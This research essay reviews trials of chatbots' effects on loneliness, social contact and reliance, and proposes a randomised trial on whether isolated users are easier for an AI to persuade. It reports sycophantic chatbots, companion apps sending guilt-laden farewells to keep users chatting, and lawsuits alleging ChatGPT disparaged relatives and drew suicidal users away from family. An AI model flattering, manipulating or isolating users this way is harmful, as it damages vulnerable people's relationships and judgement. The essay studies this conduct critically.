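*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two styles of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Guingrich and Graziano compared using Replika for at least ten minutes a day with playing word games for the same amount of time.

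Kirk and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to vary how hard it tried to befriend the user. This "relationship-seeking" behaviour included expressing emotion, joking and claiming to have had experiences of its own. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), participants had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. The chatbot supported whatever one group thought, stayed neutral with a second group, and challenged a third. A fourth group had no chatbot.

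In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers blocked more than 30 AI services in the participants' browsers for either two weeks or a single day.

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness or social health | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
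| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Voice or text | Slightly less lonely with voice | No clear difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No detectable difference | No detectable effect on relationships |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | No detectable difference | Counted within social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Flattering or neutral AI | Less satisfied with their social interactions | No detectable difference |
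| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Less lonely without AI | More people seen in person |

Only Zhao and colleagues found that AI use reduced contact with other people. Two weeks without AI raised in-person contact by 0.18 standard deviations and lowered loneliness by 0.10, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. Mood and general well-being didn't change detectably. Among the 442 people who answered another survey two weeks after the ban ended, those who had gone longer without AI were still less lonely.

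About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they weren't using it as a friend. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. About 8% of those who described how their social lives had changed mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI. For them, losing the AI changed where their information came from as well as how much company they had. If Owen had asked his sister how inheritance tax works, he might also have heard what she thought of the tax.

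One reason for caution is that everyone knew whether they had given up AI for a fortnight, so people who expected to socialise more may have noticed or reported it more. Another is that dropout was uneven. Those who gave up AI for longer could earn an $80 bonus, compared with about $6 for the others, and 86% of them finished the study, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for these dropouts, but they could adjust only for what they knew about the people who left.

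The other trials don't contradict this result. Guingrich and Graziano's trial was so small that it could easily have missed an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' trial was large enough to rule out all but a tiny harm to social health from a relationship-seeking style, but everyone in that comparison used a chatbot, so it can't show the effect of chatbot use itself. Adding ten minutes of conversation to someone's day may also displace much less than a habit built up over years. Zhao and colleagues found a larger drop in loneliness among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among people who used it for more minutes a day.

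Fang and colleagues also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks and so did socialising, but the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Their comparison of voice and text also adjusts for how long people talked. Because people assigned to voice talked for longer, this adjustment weakens the protection that random assignment normally gives.

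Their best-known result is a correlation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so the chatbot may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have seen fewer people, felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

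The same problem affects the year-long Character.AI study. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, but Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only in the second survey, at the same time as the use they compared it with. The correlations were between 0.14 and 0.17 in size, and could arise either because people with little company turned to Character.AI or because Character.AI kept them from company.

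### What chatbots say about friends and family

A chatbot could also reduce a user's contact with other people by saying things about them that make the user less inclined to call. This would fall short of the milieu control of a Chinese prison, because the user could still phone anyone.

A flattering chatbot can make friends and family seem less understanding by comparison, even if it never criticizes them. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss a problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the flattered group expected it to take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the problem, and they were more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. In the three-week trial, people with the flattering chatbot saw other people just as much, but they rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7,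 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a more obvious explanation, that a chatbot which takes the user's side in a quarrel makes the other person look worse. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. But in the three-week trial, the flattering chatbot gave more self-centred advice than the others did, and repeated advice of that kind could still strain a friendship.

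When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Offering users a more critical setting may therefore do little for those who would benefit most from it.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but more often when people discussed relationships. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, passed firm moral judgement on someone it had heard about only from the user, or wrote whole messages to a partner that the user apparently sent unchanged. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly.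 The transcripts rarely show what happened afterwards, such as whether a message to a partner ended the relationship or repaired it.

Companion apps sometimes also try to keep the user from leaving the conversation. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In more than a third, the app answered with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting for longer, out of curiosity or annoyance more than enjoyment. This is good evidence that the apps can prolong a conversation, but the experiments didn't measure whether people saw less of their friends as a result.

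### From less contact to more trust

Repeated conversations can increase attachment even as the chatbot becomes less enjoyable. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions were at first 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but this gap shrank to 4 points by the end. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and increased their wish for future AI companionship by a similar amount. A moderately friendly style had the strongest effect, while the friendliest version put some people off.

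Attachment to a chatbot may be related to trust in what it says about practical matters such as taxes. People who used the relationship-seeking versions scored about 3 points higher on a measure of reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people with the flattering chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. These trials show that a chatbot's manner can increase reliance on it. None of them reduced people's contact with others, so whether that would increase reliance is still untested.

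If Owen comes to trust his chatbot, he might reject corrections from anyone else. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested a mild version of this with 120 people. Each had a friendly conversation of about 15 minutes with a chatbot called Drew, which shared its supposed tastes in food and asked about theirs. Drew also made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction then came from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

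| Who corrected the claim | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| A web page | 2.6 | 4.8 |

All three corrections worked about equally well. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who had confided in it more changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). Among people whom Dr. Kerry or the web page corrected, confiding in Drew made almost no difference. A bond with Drew seems to have strengthened Drew's own correction without weakening anyone else's, which is encouraging for a friend who wants to correct something Owen's chatbot told him. But the evidence is thin, because each group had only about 34 people in the analysis and the difference between the correlations for Drew and Dr. Kerry was only just statistically significant. The belief was also about spinach, which few people care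 much about, and 15 minutes of small talk with a chatbot is very different from a year of confiding in one.

Sen and Lee recommend that social chatbots correct their own mistakes, because this preserves users' trust. That is good advice for an honest chatbot. But users should trust a chatbot less if it is often wrong, and a correction from an outside source helps by lowering their trust. A listener who trusts the chatbot less after one false claim should also be less persuaded by the next. Owen would not get this protection if every correction he heard came from the chatbot itself, and a chatbot that meant to mislead him would have no reason to correct itself.

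### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several families have alleged in court that this process ended in a death. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and drew him away from his family. When he said he was close to his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side of him Adam chose to show, while ChatGPT had seen everything. The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, sued that November. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his distance from them in the weeks before his suicide, and reassured him when he didn't contact his mother on her birthday.

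In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more US states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. The eight states cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Four private suits reached a San Francisco court the same day. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father says ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

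A California court is handling many of the private cases together. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits on 1 December. KQED reported the same day that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

If the quoted messages are accurate, they show that a chatbot can disparage a user's relatives over many private conversations, with nobody else there to object. The cases can't establish how often this happens, because families sue after a disaster. Users who ignored similar messages, or whom a chatbot persuaded to call home, are left out. Lawyers also choose which messages to quote, and the Raines' complaint and OpenAI's answer describe the same conversations very differently.

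The messages also don't establish what caused the deaths. Depression can make a person both withdraw from their family and spend more time with a chatbot. A complete, dated record would help, particularly if it showed whether the chatbot began criticising relatives before or after the person stopped replying to them. But even if the criticism came first, the record couldn't show what the person would have done without it.

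### Attached, distressed or persuaded

Neither the persuasion trials nor the trials of chatbots and social life show whether isolated people are easier for a chatbot to persuade. The social life trials mostly measured loneliness, attachment and contact with others. Someone could be very attached to a chatbot, and miserable without it, but still think it was wrong about inheritance tax.

Research on personal advice gives some evidence of how chatbots affect behaviour. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites evidence that people are selective, since few adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. As *Tailored to you* describes them, neither finding compares people who have many friends with people who have few.

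Two of the trials checked whether chatbots affect some people more than others. Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 Replika users as vulnerable, based on their loneliness, social health, mental health, self-esteem and neuroticism. These users didn't report a larger effect on their relationships than the other 47 did, but with so few people the trial could have detected only a large difference. Ibrahim and colleagues, with a much bigger sample, found that the strength of a person's social network didn't change any of the main effects of flattery, including the shift towards asking AI for advice.

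That second result is the best evidence so far against the idea that isolated people are especially susceptible to a chatbot's influence. It doesn't extend easily to persuasion, because a flattering chatbot supports what the user already thinks. Suppose Nadia starts at 50 on abolishing inheritance tax and her sceptical friend argues for 20. In the weighted-average model with equal weights, she would end at 35, but a chatbot that endorsed her starting view would keep her at 40. Owen would stay at 50 with or without the chatbot. Flattery could therefore influence people with critics more than people without them, while a chatbot that argued for abolition might have more influence on people without critics.

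## Trial designs that vary the user's other sources

A randomised trial could measure whether a chatbot that argues for abolishing inheritance tax has more influence on people who don't hear from critics of that position. Researchers would give some participants a second source, give others only the AI, and compare how much the AI changed each group's views. They would also need to know what sources people had before the trial, and no single questionnaire covers that.

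### Measuring contacts, loneliness and sources

The short form of the Lubben scale, a common measure of social isolation, has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends: how many the person sees or hears from at least once a month, how many they could talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help. According to Brandeis University's *Lubben Social Network Scale*, each answer scores from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people), so totals run from 0 to 30. A total below 12 counts as isolation. According to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, this means having fewer than two people per question on average.

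Owen scores 3 if his only contact is a sister he can confide in and ask for help. Nadia scores 18 if she can name three or four people for every question, even if none of them ever mentions politics, because the scale has no questions about public issues, disagreement or news. The 12-question version comes closest to covering these topics, with items on how often a relative or friend is available to talk when the person has an important decision to make. A persuasion trial would need to add its own questions, such as whom the participant has discussed inheritance tax with in the past month and whether that person mostly agreed.

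The standard questionnaire for loneliness is the 20-statement Revised UCLA Loneliness Scale. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) cuts it to three questions that an interviewer can ask by phone, about how often the person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 to 3, for a total of 3 to 9.

The three-question short version is also the better choice for a persuasion trial. Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues found in *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales* that the full scale mixes feelings of loneliness with judgements about support, such as whether people have someone to turn to. After they corrected for random error and for bias in people's ratings, the short version correlated at 0.97 with directly asking people whether they often feel lonely. A trial that used the full scale would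 partly measure support twice, which would make loneliness and isolation look more alike than they are.

Objective isolation and loneliness overlap only a little. Hughes and colleagues found that among 2,182 mostly older Americans, no single sign of objective isolation, such as being unmarried, explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness. Menec, Newall and colleagues sorted about 30,000 Canadians aged 45 to 85 into four groups in *Examining social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support* (2020).

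| Group | Share of people | Want more social activities | Household income under C$20,000 | Need help with daily activities | Highly distressed 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither isolated nor lonely | 74.7% | 47% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Isolated only | 15.6% | 49% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Lonely only | 6.7% | 67% | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| Isolated and lonely | 3.0% | 66% | 22% | 18% | 37% |

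Only about one in six of the isolated people were lonely. Menec and colleagues' index, which differed from Lubben's, gave points for living alone and for rarely seeing friends, relatives or children. *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection* warns that results from different isolation indices aren't directly interchangeable, so a trial should choose one and publish the individual answers.

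Some researchers prefer to combine isolation and loneliness into one score. *The Role of Social Isolation on Mediating Depression and Anxiety* argues for this because a count of contacts misses their quality. For example, a widow who goes to community events may still be very lonely. That is a good reason to measure both, and a combined score may work well in a study of depression, but in a persuasion trial it could hide how each one affects persuasion. A lonely woman with argumentative friends might get the same score as Owen, who is content by himself and hears no objections. She might talk to the AI for longer because she wants company, while he might believe more of what it tells him because nobody disputes it. The Canadian figures support separate scores, since lonely people were much more likely to want more social activities, whereas people who were only isolated wanted them about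 as often as everyone else.

Neither scale measures source concentration. Researchers could ask people where they get their information, but Jürgens, Stark and Magin note that people's reports of their own media use are very unreliable. Tracking software can miss sources too. In *Uncovering digital trace data biases*, Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025) found that more than 70% of participants in commercial panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy had at least one untracked device or browser. If someone used only a chatbot on a tracked laptop but read three newspapers on an untracked phone, they would appear to get all their information from the chatbot.

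Logs of AI use have similar problems. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used European data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to researchers. But a ChatGPT log doesn't show whether the user also asked Gemini for a second opinion, and in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 312 of 408 people who donated ChatGPT logs also used another AI service more than once a month. Donors can also differ from other users. Among the Character.AI users in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), those who shared their logs were more likely to be single and tended to confide more in chatbots.

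People's own reports of their AI use can't replace the logs. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 messages donated by 52 people and found that the participants underestimated how often they asked AI for judgements and decisions on personal questions. It is best to collect both logs and self-reports, as *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) did by linking users' survey answers to an automated analysis of their conversations.

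A diary might capture conversations with friends, which logs miss. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) describes a study in which people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn about a set topic each day. In a diary, they also reported what else they had tried to find out that day, and how. A persuasion trial about inheritance tax could adapt this by asking participants each day who or what had mentioned the tax and which side each source took. The question could itself prompt conversations about the tax, so every group should keep the same diary.

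### A trial with eight groups

A proposed full trial would have eight groups, combining two kinds of AI conversation with four conditions for the participant's other sources. The AI would either argue for abolishing inheritance tax or chat about something unrelated. The participant would have no other source, open web search, an opposing AI, or a friend who joins the session.

A few days before the session, participants would rate their agreement with abolition and answer the questions about contacts, loneliness and sources. Each would also name a friend who had agreed to take part. The researchers must arrange this before assigning anyone to a group, because people who can persuade a friend to join a study probably differ from people who can't. People with nobody to bring, like Owen, should be able to join too, and the software should assign them at random among the six groups that don't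 need a friend. The researchers would leave them out when estimating the friend's effect.

The persuasive AI would have the same instructions and the same number of turns in every group. People with another source would get 15 minutes to use that source, and people without one would spend 15 minutes on a puzzle, so that everyone had the same time to think or forget. If two AIs argue, the software should choose at random which one speaks last, since people may give more weight to the last argument.

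The other source has to address inheritance tax even when the first AI doesn't. Some participants would chat with the first AI about holidays, then either hear an opposing AI argue against abolition or discuss the tax with a friend. Without these groups, researchers couldn't calculate what the persuasive AI added.

People offered open web search may not use it, just as most of the Beijing students didn't use their free access to foreign news. Researchers should log the searches but still compare everyone they offered search with everyone they didn't, because keeping only the people who searched would select the most sceptical participants. To learn what search does when people use it, researchers could require some participants to spend five minutes looking for arguments on both sides.

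A real friend is harder to control than a web page, and might agree with the AI. The researchers should ask friends for their opinion in advance and tell them to say whatever they think. The average result would then show the effect of bringing a friend, including those who agree with the AI. It would not show the effect of bringing a sceptical friend, because the researchers did not choose which participants had one.

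Participants would rate their belief at the end of the session, a week later and a month later. The first rating shows whether the other source limited the AI's immediate effect. The later ratings show whether any difference lasts once everyone has gone back to their usual sources. Because everyone does go back, the people without another source are isolated from other information only during the session. If belief fell faster in the friend group over the month, one reason could be that the two friends kept arguing, and the diaries might show that.

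Moore and colleagues asked participants for a rating after every message from the persuader, and they warn that repeating the question may encourage people to stick to their earlier answers. The proposed trial could check for this effect by having a random third of participants skip the ratings at the end of the session and after a week. If their answers at one month matched everyone else's, the earlier ratings probably had little effect.

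Some participants will drop out. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, invited 2,545 Italians to have four weekly conversations with an AI, and 814 completed all four. Dropout on this scale makes a trial expensive, but it biases the result only if different kinds of people leave different groups. That could easily happen here. For example, people who dislike arguments might leave the groups that have an opposing AI.

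### Calculating the isolation difference

Each of the eight groups has an average final belief. Call it P for people who heard the persuasive AI and N for people who had the neutral chat, with a subscript of 0 for no other source and 1 for one other source. Then:

isolation difference = (P₀ − N₀) − (P₁ − N₁)

The first bracket is the AI's contribution when it is the only source, and the second is its contribution when another source is present.

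The table applies this to the earlier example of an opponent who argues against abolition and also reveals the AI's instructions. Everyone starts at 50.

| Question | Comparison | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the AI move people who hear nothing else? | P₀ − N₀ = 65 − 50 | 15 |
| How far does it move people who also hear the opponent? | P₁ − N₁ = 44 − 35 | 9 |
| How much more does the AI contribute when it is the only source? | 15 − 9 | 6 |
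| How far does the opponent move people who have heard the AI? | P₁ − P₀ = 44 − 65 | −21 |
| Where do people who hear both end up, compared with where they began? | P₁ − starting belief = 44 − 50 | −6 |

A cheaper trial might leave out the neutral chats and compare only the two groups who heard the persuasive AI. The gap between them would be 21 points, but the opponent would have produced 15 of those points even if the AI hadn't tried to persuade anyone. Only the other 6 come from a reduction in the AI's influence. Without the neutral chats, the researchers couldn't separate these two effects and might wrongly conclude that the opponent had eliminated the AI's influence.

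The trial tests three kinds of other source, so it produces three isolation differences, and comparing them would help explain the result. If search and the opposing AI left the first AI's contribution unchanged while a friend reduced it, missing facts would be an unlikely explanation, and trust or company would be a better one. If the opposing AI reduced the contribution as much as the friend did, software could protect isolated users. To separate the effect of the friend's company from that of the friend's opinions, the researchers could add two groups in which the friend joins but talks about something else. One group would use the persuasive AI and the other would use the neutral chat.

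### How many people a trial needs

The isolation difference is a difference between two differences, so it takes far more people to measure than the AI's effect does. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with the usual 5% significance test. The effect then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. If effects are in standard deviations and the groups are equal in size, the total numbers of people are:

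people needed to detect the AI's effect = 4 × 2.8² / (effect)²

people needed to detect the isolation difference = 16 × 2.8² / (isolation difference)²

A single open conversation about universal basic income shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations in the trial by Velez and colleagues. A simple trial needs about 240 people, half of them in the control group, to detect an effect of that size.

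Suppose an opposing AI halves the first AI's contribution, from 0.36 to 0.18. The isolation difference is then 0.18, and a trial with four groups (persuasive or neutral AI, with or without the opposing AI) needs about 3,900 people, 16 times as many as the simple trial. Detecting a difference half as large requires four times the sample. The required sample quadruples again because the isolation difference combines four averages, each based on a quarter of the participants, while the simple trial compares two averages, each based on half.

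A team that divided 240 people among the four groups would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the halving. It would probably report that the other source made no significant difference, and readers might wrongly take this as evidence that isolation is harmless.

Measuring belief before the session considerably reduces the number of participants needed. People already differ in their opinions of inheritance tax before they use the AI, and this variation makes the effect harder to detect. If the first and last ratings have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first removes a share r² of the variation, so the researchers need only 1 − r² times as many people.

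| Correlation between first and last rating | People needed to detect an effect of 0.36 | People needed to detect that another source halves it |
|---|---|---|
| No first rating | 240 | 3,900 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 2,900 |
| 0.7 | 125 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 1,400 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 740 |

These numbers are for the rating at the end of the session. If 40% of the AI's effect remained after a month, as in the *Levers* experiments, and the opposing AI still halved it, the isolation difference would be only 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 24,000 people without a first rating, or 12,000 with a first rating that had a correlation of 0.7 with the later one. That correlation is likely to be weaker after a month than after an hour. A trial of a few thousand people can therefore measure the isolation difference well at the end of the session, but only roughly a month later.

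Low use of the other source also increases the number of participants a trial needs. If only half of the people with web search use it, and searching halves the AI's contribution for those who do, the average isolation difference falls to 0.09. The four-group trial would then need about 15,500 people before any adjustment, which is a strong reason to require some participants to search.

The full trial with eight groups would need about 7,800 people, or roughly 4,000 with a correlation of 0.7. If people completed it at the same rate as in Carrillo and colleagues' study, the researchers would have to invite more than 12,000. That would be a large trial, though still much smaller than the *Levers* experiments, which included nearly 77,000 people. Conversations with a friend would be the hardest part to arrange, since thousands of pairs would have to find a time when both were free. It would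 make sense to start with the opposing AI, which doesn't require scheduling a second person.

### Why comparing lonely and sociable users isn't enough

A much cheaper alternative would be to add the loneliness and Lubben questions to an ordinary persuasion trial and check whether the AI moved lonely or isolated people further. This would be worth doing because it would show which users are easiest to persuade, though it wouldn't show that loneliness or isolation made them so.

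In the Canadian figures, people who were both isolated and lonely were about ten times as likely to have a very low household income as people who were neither, and about three times as likely to need help with daily activities. They were also less educated and more often depressed. If an AI persuaded them more, the cause could be any of these differences, or something nobody had measured. The persuasive effect within each group would still be correct, since the trial assigned the conversations at random. But because it did not assign loneliness at random, it could not show that loneliness caused the difference between the groups.

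Researchers can adjust for income and health, which sometimes changes the result. Menec and colleagues found that people who were isolated but not lonely were more likely to be highly distressed 18 months later than people who were neither. After adjustment, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. But researchers can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded, such as a long-standing distrust of other people that leaves someone without friends and also makes them like chatbots.

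Carrillo and colleagues' study shows the limits of this approach. People who reported that the AI had changed their opinion more tended to trust language models more, and to be more agreeable, more extraverted and fonder of effortful thinking. The link with extraversion is a reason not to assume that solitary people are always the easiest to persuade. But every participant discussed an assigned topic with one of four AIs, with no neutral chat for comparison, and participants judged for themselves how much their opinions had changed. Extraverts may just have been more willing to say that a conversation had influenced them.

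The comparison also requires many participants if researchers recruit people without selecting for isolation. About 19% of the Canadian sample were isolated. At that proportion, detecting that the AI's effect is 0.18 standard deviations larger among isolated people would take about 6,400 participants, compared with 3,900 if half of them were isolated.

To test whether a user's other sources change how persuasive an AI is, researchers have to vary those sources themselves. They can do this ethically by recruiting people who have few sources and giving a randomly chosen half of them another one. Nobody ends up more isolated than before, and the other half can get the same source after the trial.

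The trial should recruit people who have discussed the issue with nobody and read little about it, regardless of their loneliness score. In the weighted-average model, an extra neutral source reduces the AI's contribution much less if the listener already has several sources. Adding a source for people like Nadia could therefore have only a tiny effect, even if it would have protected Owen.

In a longer version, also only a proposal, volunteers could phone isolated people every week for a month. A third of participants would get no calls, a third would get calls about everyday life, and a third would get calls that also covered the issue the AI was discussing. Within each third, half would use a persuasive AI and half a neutral one. If calls about everyday life reduced the AI's contribution, company would seem to protect people even without counterarguments. If only the calls about the issue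 reduced it, the protection would come from hearing another view. The trial would measure the effect of gaining a caller, which may differ from the effect of losing an old friend.

### Consent, debriefing and stopping

Persuasion trials already have some standard protections. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, a university ethics board approved the plan, and participants gave informed consent and could stop at any time. The researchers warned them about contentious topics and told them afterwards that they had been talking to a language model.

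Consent is harder when the AI's purpose is part of what the trial tests. Honest consent requires telling people that an AI may try to influence them, but a general warning like this roughly halved the shift in opinion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Hiding the purpose would make the trial more realistic but the consent less meaningful. One compromise is to tell every group that some systems in the study may be one-sided, without saying which. The comparison between groups remains fair because everyone gets the same warning. But the AI's effect would probably be smaller than among unsuspecting users, and the difference between users with and without other sources might be smaller too, since the warning partly substitutes for another source.

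The debriefing should tell participants which side the AI was instructed to argue, correct anything false it said and give them the best arguments it left out. This matters more for isolated people, who may have nobody else to correct a false claim. The researchers should then ask for one more rating to check that the debriefing worked, and offer a conversation with a person to anyone whose rating is still far from their original one.

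If a trial has a follow-up after a month, debriefing participants early would spoil the later measurement, but debriefing them late leaves them misled for weeks. Waiting is tolerable if the AI uses only accurate claims about a policy that the participants won't vote on soon, but not if it makes a false claim about a medicine. In cases like that, researchers should debrief everyone at the end of the first session and give up the later ratings.

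Friends who join a session need their own consent form and debriefing, since they hear the persuasive AI too. Donated chat logs also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. Researchers can limit this by processing the logs on the participant's own computer and collecting only a summary, such as how many conversations mentioned tax.

A trial that recruits isolated people will also recruit people in distress, especially among those who are also lonely. Excluding everyone in distress would be safer, but researchers would learn little about the users who may be most at risk. A reasonable compromise is to exclude only people in crisis, refer them to help, and give the other participants a named person to contact throughout the trial.

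The researchers should write their stopping rules before the trial starts. They could end a participant's AI conversations if the participant mentions self-harm, becomes much more distressed, or plans a major decision because of something the AI said. Anyone who stops early should still be paid in full. An independent panel could compare harms between the groups at fixed dates and pause the whole trial if one group is doing clearly worse.

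If researchers test the main result at five evenly spaced points in a trial and stop as soon as it is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. The panel can watch for harm without showing the researchers how persuasive the AI has been.

### Could simulated users replace people?

Simulating the users would make the trial easier to run, but the evidence from Moore and colleagues suggests that the results would be a poor guide to real people. A researcher could instruct one copy of a language model to play Owen and another to play Nadia, then run all eight groups overnight without collecting consent forms, involving friends or waiting a month.

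Moore and colleagues tested simulated users against a "naive" persuader that gave no arguments and only repeated, in every turn, that the proposition was true or that it was false. An ordinary language model playing a user moved about 8 points further on a 100-point scale for this persuader than for GPT-5, which gave reasons. In one case, GPT-5's arguments against government censorship of the internet moved the simulated user by less than a point, while bare repetition moved it by 89. They did not try the naive persuader on people, but it is hard to believe that people would respond this way.

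Such errors change the ranking of persuaders. Moore and colleagues compared five recent AI models with the naive persuader. The naive persuader ranked second of the six against an ordinary simulated user, and first against a language model that also had a map of the user's supporting beliefs. It ranked last only against the researchers' own simulation, which updates those beliefs step by step. A company that used the wrong simulation to check whether its new model was more persuasive than its old one could get the wrong answer.

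Their own simulation has a weaker record in predicting particular people. When they compared its results with those of real participants who had started from similar beliefs, its average error was 14.3 points out of 100, against 14.5 for an ordinary language model. They treat this small gap as only a preliminary sign.

Simulating isolated users raises a problem that better simulations of a single conversation would not solve. If the instructions describe a user with few friends, the model may play a stereotype of such a person. A simulation that calculates beliefs needs a rule for how much weight the user gives to a second source. The trial is supposed to discover that rule, but the researcher has to choose it to run the simulation, and the choice largely determines the isolation difference, as in the models of belief described earlier.

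Simulations are still useful for rehearsing a trial. They can show whether the neutral chat strays into politics, whether the opposing AI answers the first AI's points, and whether either AI invents facts. To justify using simulations for more than rehearsal, researchers could run the trial with people, fit the simulation to data from six of the eight groups, and check how well it predicts the results of the other two.

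### Comparing an AI's influence with balanced deliberation

A trial with eight groups can show that an AI changes people's opinions more when it is their only source, but not whether the change is bad for them. Someone who learns how inheritance tax works may have good reason to change their mind. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a standard for judging such changes, based on deliberative polls. These polls record the opinions of a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree. People who disagree about inheritance tax may still accept this as a fair way to change minds.

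Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including tax, voting, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals, and the rest chatted about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views.

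Opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, and more on the proposals where the polls had found larger shifts. People who chatted about travel showed no sign of this pattern, so just talking to a chatbot doesn't explain it. The six models had similar effects.

Deliberation narrowed the spread of opinion, reducing the standard deviation of people's answers by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations it rose by about 0.1, although the rise was not clearly larger than in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. Another possible reason for the difference is that participants in the polls, unlike the chatbot users, met other people, including some who disagreed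 with them.

If that is the reason, the benchmark is relevant to isolation, because a deliberative poll gives people nearly everything that Owen lacks. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and also randomly assigning half of the participants to discuss the proposals with someone who disagrees. If those participants' opinions ended up closer to the poll results than the opinions of people who had only the AI, the lack of someone who disagrees would be part of the explanation.

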